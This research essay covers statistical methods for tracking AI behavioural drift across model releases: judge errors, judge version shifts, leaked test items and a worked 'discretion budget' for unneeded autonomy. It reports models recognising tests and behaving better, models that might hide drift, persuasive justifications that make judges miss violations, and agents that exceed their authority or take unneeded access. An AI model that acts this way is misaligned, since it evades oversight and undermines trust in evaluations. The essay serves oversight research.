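*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports a more consistent trend from a narrower test. Parikh asked 45 models to endorse one of two reasonable choices, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, with and without "right?" at the end. Adding "right?" made early GPT models agree 4 points more often and a later one agree 28 points less often. The effect went from +7 to −32 points in Claude models and from +16 to −11 in Qwen models. Two models released during the study also fitted the trend.

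The trend depends heavily on the wording. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by an average of 20 points. A developer that tracked only one of these words could easily misjudge how models respond to users in general. The tests cost a few dollars or less per model, so developers can afford to run several wordings on every release.

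### When a constant judge's errors cancel

Many behavioural tests use a language model as the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a fraction α of acceptable replies and misses a fraction β of violations. Then

measured rate = α + (1 − α − β) × true rate

If α and β are the same for two models, the first term drops out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = (1 − α − β) × true difference

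*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with a false positive rate (α) of 30% and a false negative rate (β) of 10%. With this judge, a true violation rate of 5% would be measured as 33%, and a true rate of 10% as 36%. Both measurements are far too high. The measured rate still rises, but by 3 percentage points instead of 5.

Kaplan argues that a drift test doesn't need a judge more capable than the model it scores, because a fixed judge's blind spots cancel in the comparison. If an imperfect judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured change will average zero when there is no real change, but it will understate a real one. This matters if the result counts towards a budget. With the judge in this example, a limit of 6 measured points would permit 10 points of true drift.

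The judge's errors don't cancel in a comparison between models if its error rates depend on which model it is judging. Suppose two generations of an office assistant both exceed their authority in 20% of tasks, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the remaining tasks for each. It misses 10% of the older model's violations but 30% of the newer one's, because the newer model writes more persuasive justifications. The measured rates are then 22% and 18%, so the newer model appears to have improved.

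Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. If p is the true rate for one model or one type of prompt, the judge's net error there is

b = α(1 − p) − βp

and the error in a comparison is the difference between the two values of b. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal that difference.

Crayton tested this with questions about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of replies in a balanced sample, but its false positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed 9.3 points more unsupported claims when a model was told it surely knew the answer than when it got a neutral prompt. The reference rater's labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, which was within the noise. The rater was itself a language model, so either figure could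 be wrong.

Correcting a judge's scores can make a comparison between two models worse if the correction assumes the judge has the same error rates on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by J = 1 − α − β, where α and β are the judge's two error rates. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. To avoid this, people would have to label a sample of replies from every model generation and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

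### When the judge itself changes

A series of measurements that runs for years will probably outlast the model used to score it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three judge models scored the same set of machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral judge gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a specific assessment of each one.

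The remedy depends on what has changed. If the scores have shifted but the ranking has not, a developer can recalibrate the scores. If the ranking has changed, the developer has to rescore the old items, because no conversion of the old scores can recover the new order. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is unusable for that task. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls on fixed items to find out which case applies before the new judge scores anything important.

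A newer judge isn't reliably better either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no dependable improvement across successive MiniMax models. The latest model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Developers should therefore keep every reply, as Kaplan advises, so that a new judge can score both old and new models.

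Commercial judges can also change without notice. In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li proposes a check that works like a laboratory's check standard. People label a fixed set of items once, and the current judge keeps rescoring them. Changes in the product can't affect those items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels means the judge has changed.

The usual way to monitor such a gap is to repeat a significance test after every new score. This raised false alarms in 75% of Li's data streams in which nothing had changed, because each test added another chance of a false alarm. A Page-Hinkley test, a form of cumulative-sum chart, kept false alarms within its target but detected a real shift towards leniency only 8% of the time.

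Li's method treats the evidence as a series of bets that the judge has changed. The winnings tend to grow only if it has, and the method raises an alarm when they exceed what luck would often produce. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. When tested on one real change of judge, the method detected it in all 60 runs and never raised a false alarm about the product. But if the judge doesn't rescore the fixed items often enough, a changed judge can trigger a false alarm about the product before the method detects the change.

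Some monitoring systems use a moving reference instead of a fixed one. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Target in which a language model scores product recommendations from 1 to 10. To catch gradual changes, the system compares the average score over the past 7 days with the average over the past 30, and warns if they differ by at least 1 point. If scores fell steadily by 0.08 points a day, the averages would differ by only about 0.9 points, because the midpoints of the two periods are 11.5 days apart. This check would never warn, although scores would fall by 2.4 points a month. A separate check on the share of low scores might catch the decline, and Nesen and colleagues intend the system to complement periodic rescoring of a fixed set.

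Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that retraining a judge on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. A fixed set of human-labeled items would reveal this only if some of the items fell within those blind spots.

### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A long series needs some fixed questions, but Parikh cautions that public ones can enter the training data of later models. Those models may then learn the expected answers, and their scores could improve without any change in how they behave elsewhere. Parikh recommends adding fresh questions alongside the fixed ones.

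A developer can check for a leak by running both the fixed and the fresh questions on the old and new models. If the new model has improved much more on the fixed questions than on the fresh ones, the fixed set has probably leaked. This comparison is noisier than either result alone. If each set has a minimum detectable drift of 8 points, the two results must differ by about 11 points for the developer to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Keeping questions private lowers the risk of a leak but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

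Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Two judges gave Kaplan's prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Yet answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. The most frequent mentions of being tested came from Qwen, on 75% of prompts, in an experiment that placed harmful examples in the conversation and produced no drift. Recognition therefore probably didn't distort these results, but nobody had trained the models to hide anything.

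Bosnjakovic tried to disguise the purpose of each passage by adding irrelevant blanks. GPT-5's average score was 4.65 with the extra blanks and 4.64 without them. The two versions used different passages, so the result doesn't show whether the disguise changed individual answers.

If two generations recognised tests equally well and reacted in the same way, the effect might largely cancel when their scores are compared, as a constant judge's errors do. But research that Kaplan cites found that larger models recognise tests better, so a steady improvement across generations could partly reflect growing skill at spotting tests. Kaplan also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. As defences, Kaplan suggests using unpredictable questions drawn from real use and reading the model's internal activity,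 but hasn't tested either against a model that hides its drift on purpose.

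## A cumulative discretion budget worked through

Suppose a developer gives Kaplan's self-interest questions to its first model, and the model declines unneeded autonomy, access or resources in 95% of its replies. The developer then adopts a cumulative budget under which no later model's rate may fall more than 5 points below the first model's, so the rate can't drop below 90% however many models it releases. Kaplan also treated changes within 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments.

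A five-point fall from a starting rate of 95% would double the share of replies that accept the extra autonomy or hedge, from 5% to 10%. From a starting rate of 60%, the same fall would raise that share only from 40% to 45%. A developer could limit the proportional increase in that share instead, but points make the arithmetic easier to follow.

### Successive changes sum to the total

If R₀ is the first generation's true rate and R₁ to Rₙ are the rates of later generations, then

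(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Every rate between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For example, rates of 95, 94, 96, 93 and 91 give changes of −1, +2, −3 and −2, which sum to −4, the same as 91 − 95. The developer can therefore work out how much of the budget remains from the first and last rates alone. Designers of assemblies have to combine tolerances because the assembly doesn't exist yet, whereas the developer can test the latest model.

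The identity is exact for true rates, but measured rates contain errors. Suppose the developer tests each new model alongside a fresh run of its predecessor and adds up the measured differences. If each difference has a standard error s and the errors are independent, the sum of n differences has a standard error of s√n. If every difference also has the same bias b, the sum has a bias of nb.

A small constant bias, such as a difference between servers, can therefore use up the whole budget. If the developer always ran the new model on a newer server that lowered scores by 0.5 points, ten comparisons would add up to a 5-point fall even if performance had not changed. A server that raised scores by 0.5 points would hide a real 5-point fall over the same ten comparisons.

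Testing the first and latest models together, with the same questions, judge and server, avoids this. It gives one comparison with one standard error, however many generations separate the models. The intermediate errors also cancel if the developer scores each model once and uses that score to compare it with both its predecessor and its successor, because the differences then add up to the latest score minus the first. But by then the first score may be too old for a fair comparison.

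### Detecting a fall of 1 point per generation

Suppose the true rate falls by 1 point each generation, and each comparison has a standard error of 1.14 points. That standard error corresponds to a minimum detectable drift of 3.2 points, about the best that Kaplan's test achieved with 30 questions. A two-sided test at the 5% level signals a change when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 × 1.14, or 2.2 points. The table gives the chance that each of three testing methods signals a change.

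| Generations since the first | True total fall | Latest against predecessor | Sum of separate comparisons | Latest against first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 2 | 14% | 24% | 42% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 14% | 50% | 99% |

A developer that ran all five single-step tests would have about a 53% chance of getting at least one signal. But if the models had not changed at all, the five tests would still produce at least one false signal 23% of the time. A signal at one step also gives little information about the total change.

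These figures assume unbiased, normally distributed errors. The middle column and the figures for five tests also assume that errors are independent across comparisons. That is doubtful if every comparison uses the same 30 questions, because any peculiarity of those questions recurs.

The result is also much worse on a noisier test. With a standard error of 2.86, which corresponds to a minimum detectable drift of 8 points, comparing the latest model with the first detects the fall only 42% of the time after five generations, by which time the budget is used up.

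### A margin for measurement error

A test that finds no significant change hasn't shown that a model is within the budget. To be 95% confident of that, the developer has to leave a margin:

measured fall + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 5

The factor is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because only a larger fall would break the rule, so the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. With a standard error of 1.14, the margin is 1.9 points and the measured fall must stay below about 3.1 points. With a standard error of 2.86, the margin is 4.7 points and the measured fall must stay below about 0.3 points.

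One of Kaplan's results would pass one kind of test and fail the other. With reasoning off, the Qwen model trained on 25% harmful advice showed a fall of 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.86. At that precision, a fall must exceed 5.6 points to be detected, so this one was not, but the true fall could plausibly have been as large as 9.4 points. A developer that treated "no significant change" as compliance would have released the model, while one that required evidence of compliance would not.

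*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools, and the rules cover this middle case. The operator keeps the old version if the evidence shows a violation or is inconclusive, but records which, because an inconclusive result may call for a larger test rather than a different model.

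The margin also causes some compliant models to fail. With a standard error of 2.86, a model identical to the first would fail the check 46% of the time. With a standard error of 1.14, an identical model would almost always pass, but a model with a true fall of 3 points would fail nearly half the time. Reducing the standard error this much would take about 190 questions instead of 30, if the new questions were as informative as the old ones. That is a modest amount of work for a developer, and it would make the budget far more usable.

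### Dividing the budget over ten generations

The developer may want to plan how much each release can use. The stack-up formulas divide the 5 points over ten generations as follows.

| Assumption about the ten changes | Largest change per generation |
|---|---:|
| All may go in the same direction (worst case) | 0.50 points |
| Independent and centred on zero (root-sum-square) | 1.58 points |
| Up to 20% of each allowance may be persistent shift | 1.10 points |
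| Up to 50% of each allowance may be persistent shift | 0.76 points |

The root-sum-square figure allows each release about three times as much change as the worst-case figure, but it assumes that rises and falls offset each other. The changes could instead all go in one direction if users welcome every reduction in interruptions and object when a developer reverses one. Ten falls of 1.58 points, each within its allowance, would add up to 15.8 points, more than three times the budget.

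The rate can ratchet down even if nobody wants it to fall. Suppose training moves the rate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.53 points, a third of the allowance. The developer releases only versions whose rate has fallen, perhaps because those versions finish more tasks. The average change is then −0.42 points per generation, or −4.2 points after ten generations. About one in five such lines of models would exceed the budget, compared with one in 740 if the developer released versions regardless of whether the rate had risen or fallen.

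Scholz warns that random deviations don't cancel if they all vary in the same direction. In this example, the changes are still independent, but selection has moved their average away from zero by 27% of the allowance, so even the formula that permits a 20% shift would be slightly too generous.

The developer also couldn't check such small allowances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.5 points, it would need about 1,230 questions at the better precision and about 7,700 at the worse. The allowances are useful for planning, but the developer would have to enforce the total by comparing each new model with the first.

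### Why a cumulative-sum chart adds little

The usual cumulative-sum chart, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, takes about ten readings to detect a lasting shift of one standard error, here 1.14 points. With one reading per generation and a release every three months, detection takes about two and a half years.

The chart does better if the rate keeps falling. If each reading is the total fall since the first generation divided by the standard error of 1.14, a fall of 1 point per generation gives readings of 0.88, 1.75, 2.63 and 3.51. Ignoring noise, the cumulative sum is 0.38, 1.63, 3.76 and 6.77, and the alarm comes at the fourth generation. But by then the measured fall is 4 points, more than the 3.1 that the margin allows. With a standard error of 2.86, the alarm comes at the seventh generation, two points past the limit.

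Charting each step instead of the total would be worse. At the smaller standard error, the alarm would come at the fourteenth generation. At the larger one, it would never come without noise, because each step would be smaller than the chart's allowance.

Developers could get readings more often, perhaps a dozen for each generation, by testing checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training. But they don't release most checkpoints, and some come before the training that teaches a model restraint. Neighbouring checkpoints also share nearly all their training, so their readings aren't independent and the chart's usual false-alarm rate wouldn't apply.

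Usage records arrive daily, but they also depend on which tasks people choose, what they permit and how closely they watch. A sudden drop in how often an agent asks for clarification would be a good reason to rerun the fixed test early, though the drop could not be converted into budget points. Repeating the fixed test on the same model measures the right thing, but it only makes that generation's reading more precise.

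### Establishing a trend takes far longer

The fall of 1 point per generation has been perfectly steady so far. Real changes vary, and Fan and colleagues found that benchmark scores moved by an average of 8 points, up or down, between generations of small open models. If those changes are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 10 points. Suppose a trend of −1 point per generation lies beneath changes of that size. If the changes are independent, the number of generations needed to detect the trend with 80% probability is

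(2.8 × 10 / 1)² = 784

At one generation every three months, that would take 196 years. The number of generations needed depends on the kind of score. Fan and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 7.5 points for safety-related scores, which would require roughly 440 generations, and 12.9 points for fairness-related scores, which would require roughly 1,300.

The number of generations needed depends even more on whether scores scatter independently around a steady trend line or each change builds on the last. Qwen's sharp rise and fall on one bias benchmark suggests that some models score unusually high or low and the next one returns to normal. If the scatter is independent, only about 17 generations would be needed for the same 10-point spread in the changes. Three generations per model line aren't enough to tell which description fits better.

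None of this affects how well the developer can measure the total change, which depends only on the first and latest models. The standard error is still 1.14 points, however erratically the intermediate generations behaved. A developer can therefore know that the rate has fallen by 4 points without knowing whether the next generation is likely to lower it further.

Erratic changes could exhaust the budget even with no trend. If changes in the rate of declining autonomy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the rate would fall by more than 5 points in 31% of new generations, so the first release would often exhaust the budget. The spread for autonomy in leading models could be much smaller, so a developer should estimate it from its own past models before setting a limit.

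### The latest version, the first version or all of them

Medical researchers encountered the problem of successive approvals before AI agents existed. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved, approved drugs can gradually get worse. Researchers call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same danger in diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating.

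The study measured the software's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure was more than 5 points worse and at least one was better. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measures took turns. Because each update was tested against the latest approved version, every one was acceptable, even though every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

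Testing only against the first version failed in another simulation, in which the proposals improved for fifteen periods and then alternately worsened and improved. Once the software was much better than the original, it could lose most of its gains and still pass. The 5-point budget has the same weakness. If the second generation declined unneeded autonomy 99% of the time, the third could comply at 90%, despite falling 9 points in one release. A cumulative budget therefore also needs a per-step limit.

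Feng and colleagues' preferred remedy is to test each update against every previously approved version. In their simulations, this controlled the deterioration without blocking many good updates. Applied to discretion, it would make every gain in restraint nearly permanent, since no later model could fall more than 5 points below the most restrained one before it. That may be too strict if an unusually cautious model was simply unhelpful.

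### Published proposals for budgets

Lonkar comes closest to a cumulative budget for AI agents. An update must improve on the current version in at least one main respect. On each protected ability, the operator compares it with a fixed reference version and accepts at most a set loss. Replacing the reference requires a "bridge test" of the new reference against the old one, with its own permitted loss. The largest possible loss since the original is then

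loss permitted against the current reference + sum of the losses permitted in all bridge tests

The proof uses the same cancellation as the summing identity above. If updates may lose 2 points against the current reference and each bridge may lose 1, three replacements bring the possible total loss to 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. The formula tracks this total but doesn't cap it, so a budget would also need a rule that stops the developer from making a fourth replacement, which would bring the total to 6. The losses can be added only if the measure and the mix of tasks stay the same throughout.

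Lonkar's guarantees also require a lot of data, because they assume little about how the scores are distributed and allow for a biased evaluator. In a simulation, the evaluator scored new versions too highly. An approval rule that didn't correct for this bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates, while the rule that did correct for it accepted no harmful updates. But the corrected rule approved only 66% of the good updates when it had 5,000 test results and 5,000 calibration results for each update and measure. It approved all of them with 20,000 of each. Lonkar hasn't tried the method on a real agent.

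Other proposals contain parts of a cumulative budget. *SAHOO* (2026), which covers models that repeatedly improve themselves, measures drift from the initial model so that fluctuations between cycles don't hide a long-term change. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) sets a "drift budget" for a single round of fine-tuning, measured by how far the model's outputs on other material diverge from the base model's.

That divergence is approximately proportional to the square of a small update's size, so it can grow quickly over several rounds. Suppose ten rounds each used the full budget and changed the model by the same amount in the same direction. The final model's divergence from the original would be about 100 times the budget for one round, or about 10 times if the ten changes were unrelated. A budget that restarted every round would not detect the accumulated divergence in either case.

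*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an "Agentic Autonomy Budget" of money, risk and human attention that an organisation sets for each task. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) combines the costs and benefits of a deployed AI system into one score, but sets separate limits on the probability of severe failures.

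| Proposal | What it limits or measures | Compared with | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Loss of diagnostic accuracy | Every approved version | All earlier approvals |
| Lonkar | Loss of protected abilities | A reference linked to the original | The sum of permitted losses |
| *SAHOO* | Drift during self-improvement | The initial model | Total drift |
| *SAFE-DRIFT* | Side effects of one fine-tuning round | That round's base model | Nothing |
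| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Level of autonomy | A fixed scale | The scale, but no running total |
| *Beyond Code Generation* | Money, risk and human attention | Limits set for each task | Nothing |
| Abbas and colleagues | Probability of severe failures | Fixed ceilings | The ceilings, but no running total |

None of them sets a fixed total for discretion across a developer's successive released models.

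### Unlike kinds of discretion

Critics could object that discretion isn't one quantity. Suppose a new office assistant sends messages without approval 4 points more often than the first generation but accepts unneeded access 4 points less often. With equal weights, the changes cancel and use none of the budget. If messages count double, the assistant has used 4 points. The measurements don't determine the right weights, and *Beyond Code Generation* treats the weights in its formula as a matter of organisational policy.

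The best reply is to stop adding different kinds of harm together. Abbas and colleagues' combined score includes only failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. They set separate limits for failures without one, such as a disclosure of sensitive personal data, because adding a severity rating to a sum of money produces a number with no meaningful unit. Gong and colleagues likewise recommend measuring different harms separately unless there is a stated rule for combining them. A developer could therefore keep one budget for messages, another for payments and another for access.

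Separate budgets have their own drawbacks. If there are eight budgets, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a compliant model, about a third of compliant models will fail at least one. Separate budgets can also miss dangerous combinations. Permission to read private files and permission to email strangers may each seem acceptable, but an agent with both can leak the files. Gong and colleagues list the safety of combined updates as an open problem, including whether anyone can guarantee a limit on the total loss.

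### Widening that people want

A more serious difficulty is that some increases in discretion are justified. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, it may be sensible to let it do more without asking, and a budget that counts this against the limit seems too restrictive. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should remain justified by current evidence and be able to increase or decrease. A fixed budget measured from an old model does not account for new evidence.

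The 5-point example partly avoids this because it counts only autonomy that a task doesn't need. Kaplan also kept only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. The test therefore leaves out borderline cases in which more autonomy might be justified, and these would need a separate record of what people have granted. The scoring also counts a model that openly argues for extra access as misaligned, just like one that takes it secretly. An open request at least leaves the decision to a person, so a discretion budget might reasonably treat it more leniently.

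When people deliberately grant an AI more discretion, the developer can count the increase against the budget and still approve it. When the budget runs out, somebody has to raise the limit openly and give evidence for it. This is easy if the case is good, and the record shows how much discretion has grown in total. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that delegated authority should shrink when the evidence for it weakens, so an increase could expire unless later tests continue to support it. However, if the developer approves every request for a higher limit, the budget records the growth in discretion without restraining it.

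### Training to the test

When a model's release depends on a score, the developer has a reason to improve the score without improving the behaviour, and can do so without any bad intent. Suppose the developer tests ten candidate versions, each with a true fall of exactly 5 points, and releases the one that scores best. Each version has a 5% chance that its measured fall will be below the 3.1-point threshold by luck. If the measurement errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will pass.

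Under Lonkar's rules, the developer must freeze a candidate before anyone draws its test questions, and if it changes the candidate after seeing the results, the new version needs new questions. Every test also uses part of one overall allowance for error, and the count of tests never restarts, even after a rejection. The first test gets 61% of the allowance and the tenth only 0.6%. For a single measure with an overall error rate of 5% and a standard error of 1.14, the margin at the tenth test would be about 3.9 points instead of 1.9, leaving room for a measured fall of only 1.1 points.

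Feng and colleagues note the opposite danger, that an error allowance that is never replenished eventually prevents nearly all approvals. Their method restores the allowance as old tests drop out of a moving window, which covered 15 periods in their simulations. This keeps approvals possible, but the error guarantee no longer covers the whole history. For a series of ten or twenty models, running a larger test for each release is probably better than either letting the allowance run out or refilling it.

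As long as the first model still runs, it can be compared with the newest model on new questions, and the difference between them is a new measurement of the same total. That is a strong reason to preserve old models. But an old model may be unable to attempt the long tasks that a newer agent handles, so the budget can limit only the kinds of discretion that both models can exercise. Gong and colleagues also warn that fixed tests lose coverage as new ways to fail appear.

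### Who may move the starting point

The limit doesn't cap the total fall if the developer can choose a new first generation whenever the budget runs out. With a budget of 5 points, three resets would allow a total fall of 20. A record of ten passed tests would look the same whether the rate had fallen by 1 point or by 20.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If two histories leave the same internal record but only one contains drift, no monitor that reads only that record can classify both correctly, and adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. Telling the histories apart requires outside information, such as the original model or an authorised description of what it was supposed to do. Li and colleagues also argue that the power to revise the standard should stay with identifiable people or institutions that have the evidence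 and authority to stop the system.

Other authors agree that the system shouldn't decide. According to *Accountable partial understanding*, an agent works within its policy and doesn't write it. Gong and colleagues would keep changes to evaluators and update procedures under an authority that the proposed update can't modify or replace. These rules exclude the AI system but not its developer, which also gains from a larger budget. An outside body would be safer, as it is for nuclear plants and air pollution.

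A developer may have good reasons to move the starting point. The first model may no longer run, or it may have been a poor standard. Lonkar's proof limits the loss since the original reference but doesn't show that the original was good. If the first generation accepted unneeded access in 30% of its replies, staying within 5 points of it would not make a later model good, and the developer would also need an absolute minimum standard.

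A bridge test makes such a replacement possible but reduces precision. After three replacements, the total is the sum of four comparisons, and if their errors are independent, its standard error is 2.28 points instead of 1.14. The measured total must then stay below about 1.2 points instead of 3.1 to give the same confidence. Requiring 95% confidence at each bridge separately would be stricter still, because a new reference would have to score about 0.9 points better than the old one to show that it was no more than 1 point worse.

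Running out of budget isn't a good reason to move the starting point. If the people in charge want to allow another 5 points, they can raise the limit from 5 to 10 and keep measuring from the same first model.
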